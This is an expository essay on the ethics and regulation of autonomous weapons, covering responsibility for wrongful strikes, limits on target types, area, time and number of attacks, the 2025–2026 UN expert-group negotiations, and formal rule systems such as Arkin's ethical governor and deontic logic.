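Public authorities would set an autonomous weapon's tolerance level and license each model after testing. Engineers would have to build to that level, and commanders would have to keep to the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled them and the standard permitted one attack on a noncombatant for every 100 on combatants, nobody would be to blame for a death from that one attack. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame, which is smaller than a gap in responsibility.

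They then have to explain why the standard may permit any such deaths when the attackers protect their own soldiers by putting foreign civilians at risk. They compare four policies for a population of 20 million in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
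|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F causes fewer deaths than E, but it benefits everyone else by making a million people five times less safe than they were. G is unequal too, but it makes everybody safer. H would be fairer than G, but in war nothing like H is available, because the technology removes the risk to the attacker's soldiers but only reduces the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller think the civilians could not reasonably object to G in that situation.

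On one view, autonomous weapons must meet two conditions. The risk to noncombatants must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. Suppose villagers near enemy radars face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death if crewed aircraft attack the radars, and a 1 in 2,000 risk if autonomous munitions do. The munitions meet the first condition. But if a feasible filter for weather-radar signals would reduce the risk to 1 in 5,000, the munitions fail the second condition without it.

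Whether the munitions meet the first condition depends on what the army would do without them. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam that might collapse but protects a valley from worse floods. Floods are natural, but the attacking army creates both risks being compared. The comparison is fair if the army would otherwise attack with crewed aircraft and would be justified in doing so. But if it would not attack at all without the munitions, because voters would not accept the loss of aircrews, then the villagers would face no risk from the army, and the munitions fail the first condition. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that such weapons make war too likely, but they treat it as a separate objection.

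A few strikes may also not be enough to show whether anyone is to blame. Even a weapon that exactly meets a standard of one wrongful strike in 100 has about an 18 per cent chance of making at least one wrongful strike in its first 20. A later section covers how to measure such rates.

Under this system, the relatives of someone killed by mistake could learn who launched the weapon, who set the standard and why, and they could claim compensation. They might have no one to blame, but the same is true when a properly made shell has a faulty fuse. The system meets most of Sparrow's demand for responsibility, provided that the authorities set a standard and investigate.

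### Responsibility accepted in advance

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks for the answer to the trilemma in the military chain of command. In the radar case, one officer buys the munition, another approves its target profile and a third draws the search area. None of them controls which radar the munition hits, but together they control nearly everything that makes a wrongful strike likely. Each could blame the others, so the army has to assign their duties before launch.

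Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that somebody could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This reduces the unfairness that worried Sparrow, because the officer has agreed. Her agreement can give her a duty to explain a death, see that the family receives compensation and perhaps resign. But it cannot make her guilty. If a hidden defect sends the munition into the clinic, punishing her as a war criminal would be unjust whatever she signed. The proposal also depends on the agreement being voluntary, and a junior officer who cannot refuse the post has hardly agreed.

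### What each ground implies for the limits

If the limit rests on dignity, it prohibits attacks directed at people. Engineers can build this limit into a weapon by giving it target profiles of objects only. For example, a receiver tuned to radar signals cannot select a person on foot, so the weapon does not have to recognise human beings or understand their worth. The limit still permits attacks on incoming missiles, unoccupied radar stations and other objects.

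If responsibility is what matters, the limit applies to organisations, so code alone cannot satisfy it. An army needs a licensed standard of reliability, a named officer for each launch, records of what the weapon detected, and investigators with the power to punish negligence. The same munition could then be acceptable in an army that meets these requirements but not in a militia that keeps no records. Attacks on objects would need the same arrangements, since a burning fuel depot can kill people in the next village.

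A weapon can satisfy one of the two limits and break the other. A sentry gun that fires at people under a well-run command breaks the dignity limit but may satisfy the responsibility limit. A militia's drone that targets only empty trucks may satisfy the dignity limit, but it breaks the responsibility limit.

### When the target has people inside

A ban on attacks directed at people is less clear when the target is a vehicle with a crew. It could prohibit target profiles that represent people, attacks whose purpose is to kill people, or any attack likely to kill someone.

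| Target | No profiles of people | No aim of killing people | No likely deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile over open sea | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uncrewed radar, nobody nearby | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Radar with a crew of three | Allowed | Allowed, if the commander wants only the radar destroyed | Forbidden |
| Lorry full of soldiers | Allowed | Usually forbidden, as the soldiers are the reason to attack | Forbidden |
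| Rifle in a soldier's hands | Allowed, unless the rule covers carried objects | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A rule about profiles is the easiest to check, because an inspector can examine the profiles before launch. It must also cover things that people wear or carry, or a manufacturer could claim that its weapon attacks only helmets or mobile phones. A rule about purposes fits most people's idea of attacking a person, but the munition's software would be the same whether the commander wanted to destroy the radar or kill its operators. Under a rule about likely deaths, the weapon would have to detect whether a vehicle was occupied, and the rule would exclude most tanks, ships and aircraft.

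The ICRC has proposed a legal ban on targeting people, which the next section discusses. In a 2018 report, it said that ethical concerns are most acute when weapons target humans directly, but that they might also limit attacks on objects, depending on the danger to human life. Extending the concerns to objects is consistent, because the dignity argument is hard to confine to people on foot. If selecting a man by algorithm wrongs him, selecting the three radar operators' truck by algorithm seems to wrong them too. A defender of the narrower ban could reply that the munition never reduces the operators to data, because it has no data about them, but ignoring people completely is no more respectful than representing them badly.

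The better case for a rule about profiles is practical. People on foot are the hardest targets to classify, since they may be civilians, wounded or trying to surrender, and a weapon without profiles of people cannot select them. This argument depends partly on the limits of sensors, so it could weaken as they improve. Some of the rule's boundaries are also arbitrary. Simpson and Müller suggest that autonomous weapons could attack pickup trucks mounted with heavy machine guns. Under the rule, a weapon could kill the exposed gunner by targeting the truck, but could not target a sentry standing a metre away.

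## Human control and limits on place, time and targets

A weapon whose target profiles cover only objects can still strike the wrong object, or the right one at the wrong moment. To reduce this danger, the ICRC and many states want people to limit every mission by target type, area, duration and number of attacks. A commander who does not choose each target may still be able to judge before launch whether the weapon's likely attacks are permissible.

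### Judging before launch

The argument for such limits goes roughly like this:

1. A commander may let a weapon attack without approving each strike if she has good reason to believe that every strike it is likely to make would be permissible.
2. She can have good reason to believe this when the weapon will meet only a small range of circumstances.
3. Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks keep the range small.
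4. The circumstances stay as she foresaw them until the weapon stops.
5. So, within such limits, she may let the weapon attack without approving each strike.

Someone who accepts the dignity argument will reject step 1 for attacks on people. For attacks on objects, step 1 matches how we judge artillery officers, who assess a hillside before they shell it and cannot reconsider each shell in flight. Step 2 is also plausible, because a commander can learn a good deal about what is in four square kilometres during one afternoon, but not about everything a munition might encounter in a whole province over a month.

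Step 4 is the weakest. Before testing it, we consider how much the limits in step 3 can achieve when nothing unexpected happens.

### Counting encounters

Suppose the munition meets civilian emitters that resemble its target at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of encounters is this rate multiplied by the area and the time, so for the original mission of 100 square kilometres and two hours it is 0.02 × 100 × 2 = 4. If the software wrongly accepts 5 per cent of these lookalikes as targets, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per mission, or an average of one every five missions.

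| Area | Duration | Expected encounters with lookalikes | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 2 | 0.1 |
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 0.05 |
| 25 km² | 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Missions of the smallest size cause one wrongful attack in every 40 missions. The commander can achieve this rate by limiting the mission's area and duration. To match it over the original area and time, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

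However, a smaller mission finds fewer real targets. Suppose the munition meets 0.01 military radars per square kilometre per hour, half the rate for lookalikes, and recognises 95 per cent of the radars. If the commander has enough munitions to attack every match, the original mission makes an average of 1.9 rightful attacks and the smallest makes about 0.24. In both, nearly one attack in ten is wrongful. If she launches eight of the smallest missions to make up for the lost targets, the expected number of wrongful attacks returns to 0.2.

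Shrinking a mission therefore reduces wrongful attacks only if the commander attacks less overall or chooses the place and hour better than chance. If reconnaissance shows that hardly any civilian emitters operate in one part of the area, and the rate of lookalikes there is 0.004 instead of 0.02, the smallest mission causes only 0.005 wrongful attacks on average. Eight small missions can also be better than one large one if she checks the area again before each launch. The limits then matter morally because they give her occasions to use her judgement, but that benefit disappears if she launches all eight without checking.

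Limiting the number of attacks also reduces wrongful ones. If the original mission must end after its first attack, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from 0.2 to about 0.08, because the munition will usually find a real radar before it misidentifies a lookalike as one. The limit helps even more against errors that repeat, such as when every munition in a swarm misidentifies the same model of weather radar as a target.

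### When the situation changes after launch

During the Geneva talks on 1 September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that no one can determine the exact circumstances in which a weapon will engage its target. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that operators can determine only the intended or expected circumstances, because the weather may change suddenly and the enemy will act. He was discussing how to define the weapons, but his point also refutes step 4 as it stands.

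Step 4 is never strictly true, even of a rifle. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. A bullet also arrives so soon that little can change on the way. A more defensible version of the step is that changes that would make a strike wrong are sufficiently unlikely before the weapon stops, or that someone will notice them in time to call off the strike.

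Whether this version holds depends heavily on time. Under the narrow rule from an earlier section, the munition may strike only inside a 2 km by 2 km box that a drone has just searched. In 15 minutes, someone walking at 5 km per hour can cover 1.25 km. To be sure that nobody will walk into the box during that time, the commander has to know about everyone within 1.25 km of it, which means searching about 19 square kilometres, including the box. For a two-hour mission, the walking distance is 10 km and the search area grows to nearly 400 square kilometres. If a road crosses the box, a car at 60 km per hour could reach it from 15 km away in 15 minutes, so a search before launch is not enough and somebody has to keep watching.

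Area limits therefore best protect things that stay in place, such as a clinic or a weather station, while time limits best protect things that move. Confining a weapon to a small area without a time limit protects the clinic but not a family who drive past the following week.

Delegates in Geneva disagreed about how much a human must decide for a system to fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel's delegate argued that a human has already made the critical judgement once personnel have determined the specific target. Norway's delegate wanted personnel to determine the circumstances of the engagement as well. Suppose a commander selects a radar truck by its number plate, but two hours later, before the munition reaches it, the truck parks beside a clinic. She identified the target correctly, but she judged the harm to civilians for a different place. Whatever the best definition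 may be, Norway's requirement fits the ethics better, because proportionality depends on a target's surroundings as well as its identity.

Restricting the types of target can also make step 4 more reliable. Some things, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars, are military objectives *by nature*, while others become objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to become civilian within an hour, but its crew can still surrender, so restricting target types doesn't guarantee that step 4 holds.

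### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be answerable for it. This definition does not specify how much is enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has much influence in one sense, but may have no idea what he is attacking.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

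- **Tracking**: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing**: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

The radar munition only partly satisfies the tracking condition. It responds as the commander's reasons require when the crew switch off their radar, but not when they surrender and leave the radar on, when the radar truck parks beside the clinic, or when a truce begins.

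She can improve tracking without changing the munition's software, because the system also includes the people and equipment around the munition. A drone can watch the radar, an observer can report a surrender, and a radio link can carry an order to call off the dive. She can also choose a place and time where the troublesome cases are very unlikely.

Tracing can fail even when everybody is competent. Suppose an engineer knows that the target profile matches a certain weather radar, but not where the army will use the munition. The commander knows that such a radar stands in the search area, but not that the profile matches it. Neither can foresee the wrongful strike. A short conversation between them could prevent it, so the army needs a procedure that ensures they have one. Signing a form that makes the commander responsible would not give her the missing knowledge.

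Meeting both conditions does not make an attack permissible. If a commander wants to frighten a city by killing civilians and her weapon does exactly what she wants, she controls it in the ordinary sense. The tracking condition rules out this case only if "relevant moral reasons" means good reasons rather than whatever reasons she has. On that reading, someone must decide which reasons are good before checking whether the weapon responds to them, so a theory of control cannot replace a theory of the permissible set P.

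### Operators who approve everything

One way to make a weapon respond to human reasons is to require a person to approve each attack. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think that the right amount of control differs between weapons. Their *differentiated* model ranks forms of control, from a person selecting every target to the machine attacking without human involvement. In between, the machine proposes a target, and a person either must approve it or has a short time to veto it. Strict human control is the default, but states may agree on exceptions, such as defence against incoming missiles.

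The model provides a sensible answer to an objection that Singapore raised in Geneva. One suggestion on the chair's draft paragraphs was that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, so nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good reason for an exception in air defence, but it does not justify one for the radar munition, which may circle for two hours.

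Under a strict default, the commander could not launch the munition unless somebody approved its target, even if the narrow rule made a wrongful strike very unlikely. Her mission might deserve an exception, but arguably she should not grant it herself. Commanders are likely to find exceptions for weapons they want to use, and rules agreed in peacetime are harder to bend.

Requiring an operator's approval is only worthwhile if the operator really checks each proposal. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests, makes careful checking less likely, especially under time pressure. If the machine's last hundred proposals were correct, the operator will probably expect the next one to be correct too, and may interpret an ambiguous image to fit it.

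Suppose a system proposes 60 targets an hour, of which six are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. The operator can check 20 and approves the other 40 without checking them. On average, two of the 20 she checks are wrong. If she catches 90 per cent of the wrong targets she checks, she stops 1.8 wrongful attacks an hour and lets 4.2 through. If the system proposed 20 targets an hour with the same share of errors, she could check them all and would let 0.2 through. Slowing the system to a third of its speed would therefore prevent about 95 per cent of the wrongful attacks, but it would also give the army two thirds fewer targets.

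A weapon with a human in the loop therefore needs a limit on the number of attacks, just as an autonomous one does. Without a limit, the operator may serve mainly as someone to blame. She meets the requirement to approve each attack but not the tracing condition, because she has no chance to understand most of what she approves. An army could measure the problem by inserting known false targets among the proposed ones and counting how many she rejects.

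By the same reasoning, an operator's approval is not always better than a commander's advance judgement. A commander who studies one small area for an hour before launching a munition may have more control over whom it harms than an operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike from a grainy picture. Approval has an advantage when it comes late and the operator has new information and time to use it.

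### The December draft

In the rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS provisionally accepted that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with the law. States did not have to agree on a philosophical account of control to accept this wording. The draft did not contain the word "meaningful". UNODA lists a side event during the final week of talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

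The December text prohibited using a system if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also provided that states should ensure judgement and control through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the system can undertake by itself;
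- safeguards against the system changing its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the system in time, or a mechanism by which it deactivates or destroys itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

Most of these measures support a step in the argument above. Limits on targets, area, time and attacks narrow the range of circumstances, and the safeguard on parameters keeps it narrow. If the munition could learn in flight to accept weaker signals, the false-match rate would no longer be the 5 per cent that the commander relied on. Deactivation deals with changes in the situation, but the text let states choose self-destruction instead of a timely off switch. A timer that destroys the munition after two hours would not protect a crew who surrender after ten minutes.

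### What changed in September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". Israel had objected that the old phrase encouraged the reading that ongoing human control over the system was required. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that compliance may require, and that the critical element is human judgement in applying the law. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

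The British argument is sound but incomplete. A timer controls the munition although no human touches it in flight, and it can do so more reliably than a tired officer. But a timer carries out human judgement only if someone set it for good reasons. Bangladesh worried that another phrase in the draft, under which humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", could make human involvement merely remote or procedural. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, Italy's delegate describes the agreed concepts in the same words, so the adopted text evidently kept indirect control.

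There was more agreement about continuous control than the dispute over wording suggests. Before the adoption, Turkey said, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Turkey, told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This requirement is close to the idea of judging in advance, and it applies to mines and torpedoes as well as drones.

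The main disagreement was about whether particular limits are compulsory. The ICRC said all the measures in the draft are required for autonomous weapons, although their details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC noted that some measures require only that a user *can* do certain things, and gave this as a reason not to weaken them further.

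Canada's flexibility is harmless where one limit can replace another. A munition over empty sea may not need a tight time limit, and one that flies for three minutes may not need an abort link. But if every measure is optional, an army could drop them all and still claim to exercise control. Requiring commanders to set a value for each limit, and to explain any loose one, would close this loophole and keep the flexibility.

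Several measures became weaker or disappeared:

- **Military objectives by nature.** The ICRC's August paper notes that the draft no longer restricted use to such targets, as earlier versions had.
- **Number of engagements.** During the final week, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore this limit. Others evidently considered it redundant beside a limit on the scale of an operation.
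- **Mission parameters.** After the adoption, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own parameters among the missing elements. Turkey had still been commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so the change seems to have come very late.
- **Understanding.** On 3 September, the chair explained in a United Nations transcript that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the draft would instead ensure that a system "can be understood".

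This last change matters because tracing needs a person who actually understands the munition, and a manual can make that understanding possible without anyone reading it. The number of engagements was not redundant either, because only a limit on attacks guarantees that a repeated error will stop. Limits on area and duration affect how many lookalikes the weapon is likely to meet. Panama also regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

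### The Red Cross additions

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would limit the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

It supports this ban mainly because it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violating the law. The people at risk include wounded, sick and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. It adds that police forces might use the weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify them.

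A defender of autonomous weapons could give the example of a fenced strip between two armies that no civilian ever enters. Confining the weapons to the strip would protect civilians, but a soldier might still try to surrender there. Better sensors might let the weapons recognise surrender, but they would not prevent proliferation. Even if a machine could recognise soldiers and surrender perfectly, a militia might reprogram it to attack people from one ethnic group. That gives states a reason to prohibit developing the weapons as well as using them, but only if a ban would keep them out of the militia's hands.

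Both additions would still permit the radar munition, because military radars are objectives by nature and the munition's target profile does not represent people. The restriction to objectives by nature would forbid autonomous attacks on a civilian lorry full of ammunition or a bridge that tanks are about to cross. This is a military disadvantage, but an army could still attack such targets with a weapon that a person aims.

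### Whether the limits should bind

Russia objects to new binding rules because it considers existing law fully applicable. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for further preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harmful effects in the context of humanitarian law. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

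The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, Reuters reports, and it sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgement. At the preparatory meeting, it praised the work on control and human judgement but argued that experts needed more time, especially to consider how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. It suggested subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice, because the technology is changing quickly. India added that states face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise emerging technologies.

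Austria argued that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. ThePrint reports that the chair said some states also want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International director urges states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

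Existing law already applies, as Russia argues, but it does not specify how long a munition may search or how large an area it may cover. Two careful commanders could read the same rules, and one could allow ten minutes of searching while the other allows ten hours. The United States' argument for more technical work is stronger, because a limit that suits a torpedo may be absurd for air defence. But this is a reason to set different limits for different weapons, which states can do inside a binding treaty as well as outside one.

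Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed launching negotiations at the review conference in November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on The Guardian, puts the number of states in favour of a treaty at more than 100. It says Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, while the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, although at war, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

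The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. According to Anews, the experts may also recommend its legal nature, including whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution, approved by a General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

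Supporters of a treaty could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating in another forum. South Korea warned that splitting the work between forums would make it less effective, and said that all the major states should take part. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind two of the states most likely to build the weapons, but it could still bind many buyers and make some uses disreputable.

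Even if the current measures became binding, they would leave most numerical limits unset. The ICRC told delegates in September that the draft set no maximum for the area or duration of an attack. A treaty could require a commander to limit the radar munition's search, but unless states add figures for particular weapons, she or her superiors would still have to decide whether to allow 25 square kilometres or 100.

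## Expressing the limits in formal languages

A programmer can write a search area of 25 square kilometres as four coordinates. "Do not attack anyone who has surrendered" is harder to write, because the program needs a symbol for surrender, a rule that uses the symbol, and a way to decide when the symbol applies to the people the weapon detects. Formal languages, in which every expression has an exact meaning, help a great deal with writing the rule but very little with deciding whether someone has surrendered.

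### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known formal scheme for a weapon is Arkin's ethical governor, which his team ran in a simulator in 2009. He named it after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine within a safe range of speeds. The robot's ordinary control software proposes a response to the situation, such as firing a missile, and the governor checks the proposal before it reaches the weapons.

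If *U* is the set of unethical lethal responses the robot could make, the governor must ensure that the robot's response to every situation lies outside *U*. It replaces any response in *U* with the *null response*, which means not firing. It also informs the operator and the planning software, which may look for another plan.

Nobody could list everything in *U*, so the governor uses constraints. Each constraint is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a source in the law of war or the rules of engagement, a description for human readers and a logical formula. The formula that protects cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. Constraints from the law of war apply to every mission and changing one requires special two-key permission, while those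 from the rules of engagement can change from one mission to the next.

The governor then works through four steps:

1. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that people set before the mission. Below the threshold, the robot does not fire, though it may move to get a better look.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the formula of even one is true, the robot does not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
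3. It looks for an active obligation that applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, the robot does not fire.
4. It searches for a less harmful way to strike.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* why the third step requires an obligation rather than just a permission. Before launch, the operator has to read every obligation and tick a box to accept it, so somebody has taken responsibility for each ground on which the robot may kill. "Obligation" is a slightly misleading word, because an order to attack convoys does not create a moral duty to attack them. In practice, requiring one makes holding fire the default.

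The robot may never set a constraint aside, but a human may do so after being warned and explicitly accepting responsibility. How strict the governor is therefore depends on the people who can override it. Arkin and colleagues intend the override for what Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe".

### The search for a less harmful strike

The fourth step starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The routine tests every release position from which that weapon would work and discards those that violate a prohibition. It estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties of all kinds for each remaining position and keeps the one with the lowest total. If that total is still too high for the target's military importance, the routine moves to a less effective weapon and starts again. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. The design combines two moral theories by applying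 side constraints first and counting consequences only among the options that remain.

A table sets the maximum collateral damage that each level of target importance can justify. Level 1, the lowest, justifies none. Level 2 justifies low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. The team described these values as purely hypothetical. Anyone setting real values would face the disagreement that Statman and colleagues found among officers and academics.

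The team demonstrated the governor in two simulated missions in which a drone hunted enemy forces inside authorised "kill zones". The team had set the drone's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

In the first mission, the drone found soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, a convoy had a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition covered the convoy itself, and the drone's orders obliged it to attack convoys. The search rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building and found one that spared both. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor permitted the strike because the target was important enough to allow low collateral damage.

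These missions show that the governor can change a strike as well as veto it. But in the first mission, it responded to the graves and not to the mourning. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an unlisted field, the formula would have been false. Soldiers at a funeral are lawful targets, so that may be legally correct, but many people would want to spare them for reasons unconnected with cultural property.

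The second mission reveals a flaw in the search. In the team's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four that the drone carried would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, chance of stopping the convoy, with far less danger to the taxi. The routine does not evaluate this option because it examines one weapon at a time and stops at the first whose damage is acceptable. It therefore enforces proportionality but only part of necessity. A programmer could make it compare every combination, but would then have to decide how many deaths to accept for an extra 31 percentage points of success.

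### Matthias's objections

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the comparison with Watt's governor hides a conflict of interest. A mill owner wants his engine to run at a steady speed, but an army that wants to destroy a radar also controls the constraints that might prevent the attack. Matthias concludes that the governor cannot control the robot effectively. That goes too far, because armies face the same temptation with their soldiers and still restrain them through rules of engagement. But two keys held in the same headquarters are a weak safeguard, and it would be better if an outside inspector held one.

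He also objects that the governor treats ethics as correcting deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin and colleagues do want the robot to refuse unethical orders, but it can do so only on grounds that somebody has coded. A soldier can also object to something that nobody thought to forbid.

Matthias argues persuasively that the design confuses laws, principles of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. A constraint can come from the law or from orders, but the design has no obvious place for a moral objection to a strike that both allow. He also warns that such experiments could regulate ethical questions on the battlefield ad hoc, away from public scrutiny. States could reduce this danger by publishing the constraints they derive from the law, since these reveal nothing about a particular mission.

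Arkin and his colleagues had already answered Matthias's earlier argument that nobody can fairly hold operators responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. They keep machine learning out of the ethical components. The one component that adapts can change only explicit constraints, and the operator reviews any changes before the next mission. This lets people inspect the rules, but the clash of interests remains because the army still does the inspecting. Better software would probably not satisfy Matthias. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that we would have to be talking about an alternative universe for the use of autonomous war robots to be justifiable.

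### A logic of obligation

The prototype used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as AND. Arkin told Robohub that much of his group's work has used first-order predicate logic, which can also express statements about every member of a set, such as "no civilian is within 500 metres". The prototype attached "prohibition" and "obligation" to formulas only as labels, so its logic could not be used to work out what follows from an obligation.

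*Deontic logic* makes obligation part of the logic itself. If O(*p*) means that *p* ought to be the case, then *p* is forbidden when O(not *p*) holds and permitted when it does not.

Engineers already had logics of necessity for describing what a system must do, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why those cannot replace a logic of obligation. Whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas a munition that ought to spare a clinic may still hit it. They also distinguish what a machine will do, what it can do, what it sees to and what it ought to do. If a gust of wind blows the munition away from the clinic, the munition turns away but has not seen to it that it does.

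Four rules are enough to show how deontic logic works in the radar case:

1. If a military radar is transmitting in the search area, O(strike).
2. If the target is within 500 metres of the clinic, O(not strike).
3. If the crew have surrendered, O(not strike).
4. If the munition is diving at the wrong target, O(break off).

### When rules conflict

Suppose the radar is 300 metres from the clinic. Rule 1 gives O(strike) and rule 2 gives O(not strike). Many deontic logics let us combine these into O(strike and not strike). A contradiction implies every statement, and in these logics whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too. We could therefore prove that every action is obligatory for the munition, including bombing the clinic and flying home. Other deontic logics assume that obligations never conflict, so in those the two rules are inconsistent here. According to Nallur,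 the developers of an early rule-based governor found that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee the governor's behaviour.

Arkin's governor avoids the problem by always checking prohibitions first. This works for the radar, but not for a gun that defends a hospital against rockets. If its rules include a duty to shoot down rockets and a ban on firing near hospitals, the ban always overrides the duty, and the rockets hit the hospital.

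Explicit priorities let people decide which rule takes precedence in each conflict. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that compares two actions at the highest rank where they violate different numbers of rules, and chooses the one with fewer violations at that rank. In the paper's main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, which violates a rule of rank 100, while giving false information violates a rule of rank 50. The program therefore gives false information, without anyone having written an exception that allows lying to save a life. People can also mark some rules as hard, and the program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule unless every alternative also breaks one. If two actions tie, the program reports the tie instead of picking one arbitrarily.

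This program's choices are easy to explain, but its rules are too coarse to assess proportionality. Each rule is either violated or not, so endangering one patient and endangering 40 both count as one violation of the rule protecting life. A programmer could add a rule against endangering more than ten people, but would then have to justify that threshold.

Another method attaches exceptions to rules with the word "unless". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use it for what they call social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. A rule in their style for the munition might be:

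*If a military radar is transmitting in the area, strike it, unless it is within 500 metres of the clinic, in which case hold fire, unless the crew have surrendered, in which case hold fire and send for troops to collect them.*

The formal language treats the second "unless" as an exception to the first, so it takes effect only if the radar is near the clinic. If the crew surrender 5 km from the clinic, the munition still strikes, although the rule looks reasonable in English. To correct the rule, the programmer has to change the first exception to "unless it is within 500 metres of the clinic *or the crew have surrendered*".

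| Near the clinic? | Crew surrendered? | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Strike | Strike |
| Yes | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Yes | Yes | Hold fire, send for troops | Hold fire, send for troops |
| No | Yes | Strike | Hold fire, send for troops |
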